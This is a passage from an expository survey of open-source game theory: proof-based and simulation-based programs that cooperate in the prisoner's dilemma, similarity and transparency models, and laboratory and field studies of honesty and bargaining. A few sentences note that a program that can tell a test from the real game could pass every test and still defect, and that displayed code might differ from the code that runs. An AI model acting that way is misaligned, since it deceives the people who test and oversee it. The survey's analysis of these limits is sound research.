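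When two of these programs meet, they cooperate. This is counterintuitive because each searches for a proof about the other, which is searching for a proof about the first, so it seems that neither search could succeed. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, presented the puzzle to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

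The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems strong enough to prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if *C* has a proof, then *C* is true", then it can prove *C* itself. Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *C* had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make *C* true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *C*, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

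That may look like a trick, so it is worth following how the theorem works in this case:

1. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Putting Ψ together with the fact that Ψ has a proof yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
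3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is Ψ itself, so these steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Only step 3 depends on the rule the programs follow. Ψ refers to itself directly, so the argument doesn't require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

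A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. Using a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, they show that two programs with the same limit cooperate once *k* is large enough. Nobody seems to know how large *k* must be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem. Ten characters are too few even to prove that a program which always defects will defect. The search can also be slow, since trying every string in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the length of the proof grows. But if the designers put the expected proof first in the list, the search ends in a fraction of a second.

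The argument also doesn't require certainty. In a probabilistic version, each program cooperates with probability *s* if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. Critch and colleagues show that the probability that both cooperate is then at least 2*s* − 1, which is 90% when *s* is 95%.

The proof-based program defects against an opponent whose code is so tangled that no proof of its cooperation fits within *k* characters, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Principals who expect their agents to face proof-based programs therefore have a reason to make those agents easy to read. In bargaining over a price, by contrast, a party usually does worse when the other side knows its limit.

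The same logic can lead programs to defect. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would make both defect, and Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists.

When a trusting program meets a strict one, the strict program defects and the trusting one cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices. The strict program can't be the one that cooperates, because the trusting program would then be exploiting it.

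Full access to a counterparty's code does not guarantee knowing what it will do, since even experts can misjudge programs they wrote themselves. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects", and they thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program when *k* is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the statement it was trying to prove is true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists.

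### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also run its opponent and copy what it does. But if the opponent does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever reaches a decision.

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) solved this with a small amount of unconditional cooperation. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, the program cooperates outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its decision. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and each simulating program copies that decision, so both programs cooperate every time.

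The pair is also an equilibrium. Suppose one player switches to a program that always defects. The simulating program then cooperates 1% of the time and defects otherwise. With payoffs from 0 to 1, the defector gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/3, or 0.34, instead of the 0.67 it could have had by cooperating. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program for conditional disclosure uses the same device and has the same small vulnerability to cheats.

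The simulating program doesn't require the players to agree on an exact program text or use formal logic. It only has to run its opponent, so it works even on an opponent that nobody understands. But an opponent that could tell it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Oesterheld argues that simulation also takes less computation than a search for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be faster if it starts with hypotheses that cut short the loops of mutual prediction. Neither claim applies much yet to large neural networks. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, notes that when two models are transparent to each other, at least one must take as input a model at least as large as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs. Oesterheld,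 Treutlein and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose models in this setting.

### What players can do with partial information

Full transparency is also rare in practice. One agent may be able to query another without seeing its code, or may know only that the same company built both. Economists and computer scientists study how much of the cooperation possible under full transparency remains in these cases.

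Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study translucent players, who believe that others may notice a change of plan and respond to it. Suppose you intend to cooperate but consider defecting instead. You think the other player will detect this with probability *d* and defect too. With the payoffs above, your expected payoff from defecting is (1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × 1/3, or 1 − 2*d*/3. This is less than the 2/3 from mutual cooperation when *d* is above 1/2, so you do better by cooperating if you think the other player is more likely than not to detect the change.

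Critch and colleagues think translucency describes human institutions better than full opacity does. However, Halpern and Pass's results assume common knowledge that the players are rational and would remain so if someone changed plans. Critch and colleagues suspect this assumption is unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions.

#### A single number for similarity

Oesterheld and colleagues reduce what each agent sees much further, to a single number measuring how different the two agents' policies are. This number might come from a mediator who has examined both.

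In the main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each principal chooses only a threshold for its agent. The agent sees a single number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each agent. It cooperates if that number is no greater than its own threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the gap is 1/4. The first agent cooperates when its error is at most 1/4, and the second when its error is at most 1/2, so they cooperate 25% and 50% of the time.

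If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both agents always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, its agent cooperates 80% of the time. The change also opens a gap of 0.1, so the other agent cooperates only 90% of the time. The first principal gains 0.2 because its own agent cooperates less and loses 0.3 because the other agent does too. Its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, and a threshold of 1 on both sides is an equilibrium.

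The result depends on how much cooperation is worth. If mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and exploiting a cooperator gives 3, the principal loses exactly as much from the same change as it gains. This game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, rescaled, so similarity only just supports cooperation in it. The distribution of errors also matters. If errors in that game follow a bell curve, both principals must choose the same threshold, which can't be above the curve's peak, so the agents cooperate at most half the time.

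Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a much more general result. If an outcome gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff, then some measure of difference supports that outcome in equilibrium, even if the measure can only take the values 0 and 1. The same condition describes which outcomes programs with full access to each other's code can achieve.

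The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the measure in its proof gives 0 if the other player submitted exactly the intended policy and 1 otherwise. This works like the copy-matching program, except that whoever computes the measure now does the matching. For more natural measures, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a narrower but perhaps more useful result. In symmetric games like the prisoner's dilemma, and under some conditions on the measure, only one equilibrium is efficient, and it gives both players the same payoff.

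#### Beliefs about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues let transparency vary continuously. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A fixed rule, which they call a transparency map, turns the opponent's actual program into this belief. If the belief always puts 100% on the right program, the players are in an ordinary program game. They are playing the prisoner's dilemma without any code to read if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

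Some information about another player's program is provably useless for cooperation. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. Then no program can reward or punish what the other actually does, and the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, at least when neither player chooses its program at random. Knowing that your counterparty runs on a certain company's model therefore helps only if that fact limits how it can behave. Test runs have the same weakness, because a program that can distinguish a test from the real game can pass every test and still defect.

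Their experiments use a library of eight programs, including programs that always cooperate or always defect, the strict and the trusting proof-based programs, and several that decide by simulation. The payoffs are those of the main similarity example minus 1, so mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 0.

At full transparency, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both players always cooperate. In the second, they defect. In the third, they randomise among three programs, and both cooperate in 11 of 18 cases, with an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose the strict proof-based program with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program is necessary for full cooperation.

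To find out which equilibrium players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which affects some of the programs' payoffs. Under the opposite answer, 95.9% of populations ended in full cooperation.

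They then lowered the transparency, which they measure from 0 to 1 as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Each program's belief about its opponent favours programs that resemble the true one, either in how they act against the rest of the library (behavioral signals) or in their code (syntactic signals). Each program also has a caution level. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency.

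The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium with behavioral signals. The last column converts this into the number of equally likely programs that would leave the same uncertainty.

| Caution | Transparency needed | Equivalent number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
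| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Outcomes changed abruptly at each threshold. At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, apart from a few narrow ranges in which they cycled without settling. Syntactic signals produced the same pattern, with a threshold of only 0.07 at a caution of 0.5. If the problem about proofs has the opposite answer, there is no longer a single clean threshold, although high transparency still leads to full cooperation.

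At moderate caution, players can therefore cooperate while still quite unsure whom they face. The exact thresholds deserve less weight, both because the library is so small and because of how the belief is constructed. It always gives the highest probability to the program the opponent actually submitted, so a program that acted on the most likely candidate would identify every opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The programs in the experiment add up probabilities instead, so the thresholds reflect their caution as well as a lack of information. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency must always help in theory, since it changes what the programs receive and may change how they act.

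### False code and mutual defection

All these models assume that the code or signal a player sees is genuine. A principal who could display the strict proof-based program while running one that always defects would get the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. If both principals could do this, each could change its behavior without the other seeing it, and by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on useless information the players would again be playing the original game. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that their own devices still require someone to check that the displayed code is the code that runs.

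Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If your counterparty submits a program that defects regardless of what it reads, you can do no better than to defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this holds for every transparency map, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for every measure of similarity. Transparency also adds equilibria that divide the gains unevenly. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 1, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, giving them payoffs of 0.44 and 0.78 respectively. Both players still prefer this to mutual defection, so neither has a reason to deviate.

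The evidence on which equilibrium players would reach is mixed. Duclaux and colleagues' populations nearly always reached cooperation, but they began with ready-made conditional cooperators. When the researchers added two programs designed to trip up the proof-based ones, 2.5% of populations failed to cooperate. In some of these, the strict proof-based program had become so rare that it earned a positive payoff only when it met copies of itself, which is the problem that Gauthier's *r* describes. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents started with random policies and each learned the best response to the other. They generally ended up defecting, and reached partial cooperation only after a first round of training had taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies.

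## Laboratory experiments on how people read each other in bargaining

People can talk before they bargain, even though they cannot read each other's code. Experimenters have measured how much talking helps by having volunteers play the sealed-bid game, usually with the seller's cost and the buyer's value drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. In that version, the best equilibrium captures about 84% of the possible gains from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that self-interested players should not do better by talking.

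### The sealed-bid game with and without talk

Traders who can't talk behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) followed individual traders over 50 rounds and found that their bids agreed well with the linear equilibrium, as *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* had before it. In *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012), 18 subjects played 49 rounds with changing partners and captured 73% of the possible gains.

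Communication can take bargaining pairs well past the ceiling. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, compared pairs who met face to face before bidding, pairs who exchanged written messages, and pairs who did neither. Pairs who could communicate captured 98% of the possible gains. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, also found that pairs who communicated exceeded the ceiling, especially when they met face to face.

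Valley and colleagues attribute this to what they call dyadic strategies, in which a pair settles on a single price that reflects both their values. Under the equilibrium rules, a buyer with a value of 60 and a seller with a cost of 45 miss a worthwhile sale. If they first tell each other the value and cost, they can agree on 52.5 and both write that down.

Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to break this agreement. If the seller asks 52.5, a buyer who bids less loses the deal, and one who bids more pays more. But either could lie earlier, when they state their numbers. A buyer with a value of 90 could also claim 60 to bring the price down, and if every such buyer did, the seller would learn nothing from the claim. The theorem assumes that people will lie whenever they gain from it, and pairs can exceed the ceiling only because some people don't.

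Not every experiment finds such a large effect. Sopher and Sopher let subjects chat anonymously by computer. Pairs who chatted before learning their own values or costs captured 81% of the gains. Pairs who chatted afterwards captured only 70%, far below the 98% mentioned above and slightly less than the 73% captured by pairs who couldn't talk. In the group that chatted afterwards, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less than without chat. They still learned some information about each other, since a buyer's bid rose by 0.09 for each extra unit of the seller's cost, and a seller's ask rose by 0.14 for each extra unit of the buyer's value. The paper is a preliminary version with one session per condition, so the difference between 70% and 73% may be due to chance.

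Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, chose costs and values for which every worthwhile sale is possible in theory. The seller's cost was equally likely to be 10 or 70, and the buyer's value was equally likely to be 30 or 90. Trade is worthwhile unless the cost is 70 and the value is 30. In the efficient equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 10 and a buyer with a value of 30 both name a price of 30, while a seller with a cost of 70 and a buyer with a value of 90 both name 70.

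In the sessions without talk, 272 students at the University of Nottingham took part. In two further sessions of 16 students each, pairs talked face to face for three minutes before bidding. Without talk, pairs completed 85% of the sales worth 80 points but only about half of those worth 20. If each kind of pair is equally common, these rates imply that they captured about 73% of the gains. With talk the figure was 88%, but the draws happened to favour easy sales. If each kind of pair had been equally common, it would have been about 86%.

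| Experiment | Condition | Share of gains captured | Theoretical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sopher and Sopher | No talk | 73% | 84% |
| Sopher and Sopher | Chat before learning own number | 81% | 84% |
| Sopher and Sopher | Chat after learning own number | 70% | 84% |
| McGinn and colleagues | Face to face or written messages | 98% | 84% |
| Possajennikov and Saran | No talk | about 73% | 100% |
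| Possajennikov and Saran | Face to face | 88% | 100% |

Sopher and Sopher also tested something close to verifiable disclosure. Both traders could opt into an arrangement that divided the true gains from any sale equally. This was possible because the experimenters knew both numbers and revealed them afterwards. Groups that had this option captured 87% of the gains if they chose before learning their numbers and 82% if they chose after. Adding chat raised these figures to 90% and 84%.

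But only about 55% of pairs opted in. Some traders who already knew their numbers had a good reason to refuse. A seller with a cost of 0 expects to gain 25 on average from equal division but about 28 from the equilibrium of the sealed-bid game, because she can hide her low cost there. By the same calculation, sellers with costs below about 15 and buyers with values above about 85 do better by staying out. Traders who had not yet seen their numbers had no such reason, since both sides gain on average by opting in, yet 39% of those pairs stayed out when they couldn't chat.

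### Honesty, lie detection and coordination

Talk could help because people catch each other's lies, because they lie less to someone they are talking to, or because it lets them coordinate on a price. The reason matters for other kinds of bargainer. Two programs could coordinate on a price as easily as two people, but they might have no reluctance to lie and no face to read.

Messages can help players coordinate even when they have nothing private to reveal. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reports results from games of this kind. In one, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. They succeeded 41% of the time without messages, 55% when both announced their plans at once, and 95% when only one did. In another game, both players do best if both take a risk, but each also has a safe alternative. Hardly any pairs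 took the risk together without messages, while 53% did when one player could announce a plan and 90% did when both could.

In the sealed-bid game, however, the pair also needs to know which prices would suit them both, and this depends on honest statements. Students' statements in the Nottingham transcripts can be checked against the numbers they actually held. A seller with a cost of 70 or a buyer with a value of 30 has little room to bargain, and 94% of these students told the truth. A seller with a cost of 10 or a buyer with a value of 90 has much more to hide. Of these students, 56% told the truth, 36% claimed to hold the less favourable number, and the rest gave no clear answer.

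The 56% who were honest gave up money. Suppose the seller's cost is 10, the buyer is honest, and they split the difference between their stated numbers, as almost all pairs who agreed on a price did. If the seller is also honest, she gains 40 when the buyer's value is 90 and 10 when it is 30, an average of 25. If she claims a cost of 70, she gains 70 when the buyer's value is 90 and nothing when it is 30, an average of 35. So lying earns her more on average unless she expects many buyers to lie as well. When the stated numbers left room for a deal, 89% of pairs agreed on a price, and 86% of those agreements held.

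Students in the sessions without talk were much less forthcoming. Those with costs of 10 or values of 90 entered their true number only about 7% of the time, and that rate hardly changed when the instructions asked them to report their cost or value instead of naming a price. A buyer who bids a tiny amount below his value gets a better price without losing any profitable sale, and the same logic applies to sellers, so the 7% figure isn't a direct measure of dishonesty. But *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* finds that people keep misstating their values in sealed bids even when truthful bidding is strictly dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Honesty in the talk sessions therefore seems to depend on the conversation, and isn't simply a habit that people bring to every bargain.

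There is much less evidence that people catch lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined 206 studies in which more than 24,000 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe what they heard, so they correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

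In the Nottingham game, a buyer would learn far more from knowing how often people lie in that situation than from such a skill. Suppose a seller says that her cost is 70. Given the rates of honesty above, and if both costs are equally common, the statement is true about 72% of the time. A buyer with the average accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's review should raise this estimate to 75% if he thinks she sounds truthful, and lower it to 68% if he thinks she sounds like a liar.

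When some bargainers lie, honest ones can lose too. Possajennikov and Saran attribute the remaining losses to students who misstated their numbers and to others who therefore didn't believe true claims of a high cost or a low value. In Ert, Creary and Bazerman's *Cynicism in negotiation* (2014), communication could even make buyers more sceptical. A buyer who hears a seller praise her goods may wonder why she is doing it.

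Seeing the other person may matter for reasons unrelated to lies. In *Behind the Screens*, Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023) had pairs bargain with full information about each other's payoffs. One player could impose an outcome alone, but the pair could earn more in total by choosing a different outcome and sharing the money. In the older experiment they based theirs on, for example, the player in control could take $11 and leave the other with nothing. Another option paid the controlling player $4 and the other $10, so both would be better off if the other player then handed over $8.50.

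Having players talk by text chat instead of in person reduced the share of efficient choices by 22.5 percentage points, even though neither player had hidden payoffs. The players in control became more than four times as self-regarding, often rejecting the other player's offers and imposing their own choice. In later rounds, nearly every face-to-face pair found the efficient outcome, compared with about 80% of pairs using chat. Backstrom and colleagues think players in control may hold back in person to avoid conflict, because real concern for the other player's income should have persisted in chat.

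Bargainers don't always need to see each other's faces, however. Crawford reports that in an early version of Valley's study, pairs who exchanged written messages also often exceeded the ceiling. Among the experiments that Backstrom and colleagues review, one found that groups cooperated as much when they used a chatroom as when they met, but less when their messages were limited to numbers. Another found that visual cues were crucial to cooperation. The evidence suggests that words are often enough to coordinate, and that physical presence makes some people more honest or less greedy. Catching lies probably accounts for little of the gain.

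### Emotions as evidence of a commitment

Poor lie detection is awkward for one influential account of human cooperation. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions solve problems that a purely self-interested person cannot. Two people known to care only about money would never start a profitable business together if either could cheat without being caught. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating makes a better partner, because guilt makes that person less willing to cheat when the chance comes. Anger can work similarly. If a man is known to fly into a rage when cheated, others will expect him to retaliate even when he would lose more than he recovered, so they are less likely to cheat him.

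These emotions help a person bargain only if others can tell that the person has them. Frank argues that some signs of emotion are hard to produce or suppress at will. Few people can deliberately move the muscles that raise the inner ends of the eyebrows in grief, for example, and people can't easily stop themselves from blushing. An emotional disposition therefore becomes a credible commitment when it comes with a visible sign that is hard to fake.

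The signs don't have to be perfect. Frank expects honest and dishonest people to exist side by side, because checking a partner takes effort. If nearly everyone were honest, people would stop checking and cheats would prosper. As cheats became common, people would check carefully again, and honest partners could find each other. This resembles Gauthier's population of conditional cooperators, but Frank also explains how the cooperators recognise each other.

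Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested part of this account in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers met in groups of three for about half an hour. Each then privately played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. Participants cooperated 73.7% of the time. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time, and predictions of defection 56.8%, about twice the 26.3% that random guessing would achieve.

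The subjects clearly did better than chance, but their practical advantage was small. The figures imply that they predicted cooperation about 81% of the time and were right in about 76% of cases overall. Someone who predicted cooperation for everybody would have been right in 74% of cases.

The figures also imply that subjects expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. These rates let us estimate whether being recognisably cooperative would be an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 1, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3. Suppose the 74% who cooperated were instead conditional cooperators, who cooperated with each other 89% of the time and with defectors 60% of the time. Being treated better than defectors would raise a conditional cooperator's payoff by about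 0.14 on average, but cooperating with 81% of partners would lower it by about 0.27, so defectors would still do better. For conditional cooperators to do better at this level of accuracy, each cooperative act would have to raise the other player's payoff by nearly four times as much as it lowered their own.

This calculation is rough, because people outside the laboratory can talk for longer, ask others about a partner, and choose whom to deal with. But it suggests that getting to know someone for half an hour is not enough on its own to make honesty profitable in a single encounter with modest gains from cooperation.

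Later tests support the finding that people can predict each other somewhat. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three more studies of this kind for *We Can See Inside* (2016) and pooled them with all the replications they could find. They concluded that people predict each other's choices better than chance after a brief meeting, even when their partners know about the game and have an incentive to deceive. A group led by the psychologist David DeSteno, which included Frank, compared in-person conversations with text chat in *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (2012). People who had met in person predicted their partner's generosity more accurately, although partners were about equally generous in both conditions. The group linked less generous behavior to a set of gestures: touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning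 away. When a robot made these gestures during a conversation, people trusted it less.

That last result supports Frank's view that people respond to bodily signs, but it also shows that such signs can be weak evidence of intentions. The robot had no intentions to reveal, and its operators could have chosen reassuring gestures as easily as suspicious ones. Frank's argument depends on the signs being involuntary, but a machine's designers decide what signs it gives.

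These results don't really conflict with the 54% from lie-detection studies. In those studies, a judge usually assesses a particular statement, often from a short recording, whereas Frank's subjects could question each other for half an hour and had to judge what kind of person they were dealing with. It may be easier to recognise a generous person than to spot a lie about a number. If so, people's ability to read each other would help more with judging plans and commitments than with judging reservation values.

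### Feeling more transparent than one is

Bargainers also tend to overestimate how well others can read them, a bias psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec demonstrated it in *The Illusion of Transparency* (1998), partly with a game in which one member of a small group lied while the others told the truth. The liars expected about half of the others to identify them, but only about a quarter did.

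Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec found the same error among bargainers in *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations* (2003). Negotiators who tried to hide their preferences overestimated how much they had revealed. In a second study, experienced negotiators who wanted to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners had understood those preferences. A third study ruled out the explanation that people simply assume others know what they know.

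The illusion could hurt or help a bargain. A seller who thinks she has made it obvious that she needs a quick sale may take a slow reply as a deliberate attempt to exploit her, when the buyer hasn't noticed her urgency. But someone who thinks a lie will show on his face may decide not to tell it. Some of the honesty in face-to-face bargaining might come from this mistaken fear, though none of these experiments tested the connection. If it does, bargainers who knew how opaque they are would lie more.

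### When only one side knows what there is to share

Bargainers may also reveal information through their offers. Camerer, Nave and Smith studied this in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (2018), using a game in which the players didn't talk. Two players had ten seconds to divide a sum of money, and each could see the other's offers change on a screen. The sum was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6. One player knew the sum, while the other knew only the odds. If they didn't agree in time, both got nothing, an outcome the researchers call a strike.

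Strikes arise because the informed player wants to pretend that there is little to share. If the other player always accepted 50 cents when told that the sum was $1, the informed player would claim it was $1 every time. In equilibrium, a low offer must therefore carry a large enough risk of a strike to deter an informed player who has more to share from making it.

Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, set out two such equilibria. In the first, the uninformed player gets $2 whenever the sum is $4 or more, and those pairs always agree. Smaller sums are split equally, but pairs agree only 80% of the time at $3, 60% at $2 and 40% at $1. If the sum is $4, the informed player can pay $2 and keep $2 for certain. Pretending the sum is $3 would mean paying $1.50 and keeping $2.50, but with only an 80% chance of a deal, that also averages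 $2, so the informed player gains nothing by pretending. Strikes, or failures to agree, waste about 10% of the money on average.

In the second equilibrium, pairs split every sum equally, which gives the informed player more reason to pretend the sum is smaller than it is. Strikes remove this temptation only if they occur at every sum below $6, rising from one game in seven at $5 to five in seven at $1. These strikes waste about 24% of the money.

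Strikes became rarer as the sum grew, as both equilibria predict. They were therefore most common when subjects had the least to lose, as expected if people are suspicious of low offers. Subjects split small sums equally, and most payoffs from large sums were close to one equilibrium or the other.

The researchers then measured how much the offers revealed. They trained a statistical model on features of the bargaining recorded early in each game, using a method that discards unhelpful features, and tested it on games that were not in the training data. It predicted which pairs would fail to agree about as accurately as a model given the size of the sum. A model given both kinds of information was more accurate than either, so the offers must also have contained other information about the likely outcome, perhaps how stubborn the players were.

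A bargainer with this model could not necessarily read its counterparty's private information. The model predicted whether a pair would fail to reach a deal, which depends on both players, and nobody was trying to mislead it. An informed player who knew that software was analysing the offers would have a reason to change how they moved their offers. Camerer, Chen and colleagues see a more hopeful use for such measurements, because bargaining procedures can waste less when they draw on observable signs of what each side knows.

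Some bargains would have failed even with perfect information about the money. Camerer, Nave and Smith describe earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which players divided points that were worth a different amount of money to each player. In theory these players should always have agreed, but 10% to 20% of the bargains failed. Many failed because the players disagreed over whether to split the points or the money equally, with each favouring the rule that paid them more.

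### Students and small stakes

Most subjects in these experiments were students bargaining over small sums. Those in the Nottingham sessions without talk earned about £14 on average for up to two hours. In the sessions with talk, the lie about a cost of 10 was worth only about £1 on average against an honest buyer. A student may give up £1 to avoid lying to another student's face, but we can't infer from this what a company would do for £1 million. The sessions with talk also paid five times as much per point as those without, so the Nottingham comparison does not separate the effect of conversation from the effect of higher pay.

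Results may depend on which students take part. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan found that economics students defected in about 60% of prisoner's dilemmas, and other students in about 39%. Professional negotiators could differ from both groups because practice has made them better at hiding their limits or they have reputations to protect.

The experimenters also made the bargains unusually simple. They assigned each trader an exact limit and told both sides the range it came from. A real seller may not know her own limit exactly, and her buyer has to guess the plausible range. She may also be bargaining for an employer who will judge her by the price she gets, which gives her a stronger reason to lie and someone else to blame for it.

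## Records of real negotiations, by people and by AI agents

Used-car dealers bargain for a living and over thousands of dollars, so their records can show whether practice and higher stakes eliminate the failures seen in laboratories. The records are hard to interpret because when a negotiation fails, the seller may have valued the car more than the buyer did, in which case both were right to walk away. Bradley Larsen, then an economist at Stanford, notes in VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* that nearly every study of real bargaining data assumes the parties never miss a worthwhile deal.

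### What used-car dealers lose by haggling

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, avoided that assumption by studying about 265,000 negotiations that followed wholesale car auctions in the United States. At these auctions, dealers buy cars from other dealers, banks and rental companies, and each seller sets a secret minimum price. The highest bid falls short of this minimum more than two thirds of the time. The highest bidder and the seller then bargain, with the auction price as the first offer.

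Larsen estimates what the cars are worth to buyers from the auction bids, and what they are worth to sellers from their replies to the first offer. If a seller accepts $8,000, the car is worth no more than that to her, and if she ends the talks, it is worth at least that. A counter-offer is less informative, so Larsen can only estimate a range for sellers' values.

About 35% of the negotiations failed. Larsen estimates that 17–24% of all negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so about half or more of the failures were missed deals. These missed deals cost 17–23% of the possible gains on cars that dealers sold, and 12–20% on cars from large fleet and leasing companies.

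These losses are close to the 16% that traders lose in the best equilibrium of the sealed-bid game, but hidden information accounts for much less of them. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure under the constraints of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would lose only about $9 to $59 per car on average in this market, because the sales it missed would have produced little gain. The actual bargaining lost a further $377 to $1,123 on dealers' cars and $223 to $834 on the others.

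Seeing each other's limits might have been worth more than $59 to the dealers, because that figure is the cost of hidden information under an ideal procedure, run by someone like the clerk in the theorem's proof. Dealers who haggle can also lose a deal by holding out to look tough, and they would have less reason to do so if both limits were common knowledge. Larsen's figures imply that a better procedure could recover most of the loss while the limits stayed hidden. They don't show how much of it transparency would recover if the dealers kept haggling as before.

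Larsen offers several explanations for the gap. Bargaining by alternating offers has many equilibria, and the dealers may have settled into an inefficient one. Every equilibrium may also lose some of the gains from trade. The ideal procedure may itself be impractical, because its rules could be too complicated and it assumes common knowledge of how likely each side's possible limits are.

Whether a negotiation succeeds also depends on who carries the offers. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that employees of a third-party company mediated by phone. The best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They succeeded by helping the parties agree sooner rather than by pressing those who disagreed to keep going.

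### Messages on eBay Germany

eBay's Best Offer feature lets a buyer propose less than the listed price. The seller can accept, decline or make a counter-offer, which the buyer can answer in the same way. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined bargaining over more than 25 million listings and found that a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Theory predicts immediate agreement when both sides know each other's limits, but a high enough offer will also produce it.

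Bargainers on the German site could originally exchange only numbers. From 23 May 2016, desktop website users could attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer, but mobile app users could not. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, used this change to measure the effect of talk on 3.3 million bargains in the four weeks on either side of it. The average asking price was about $100, and 44% of the bargains ended in a sale.

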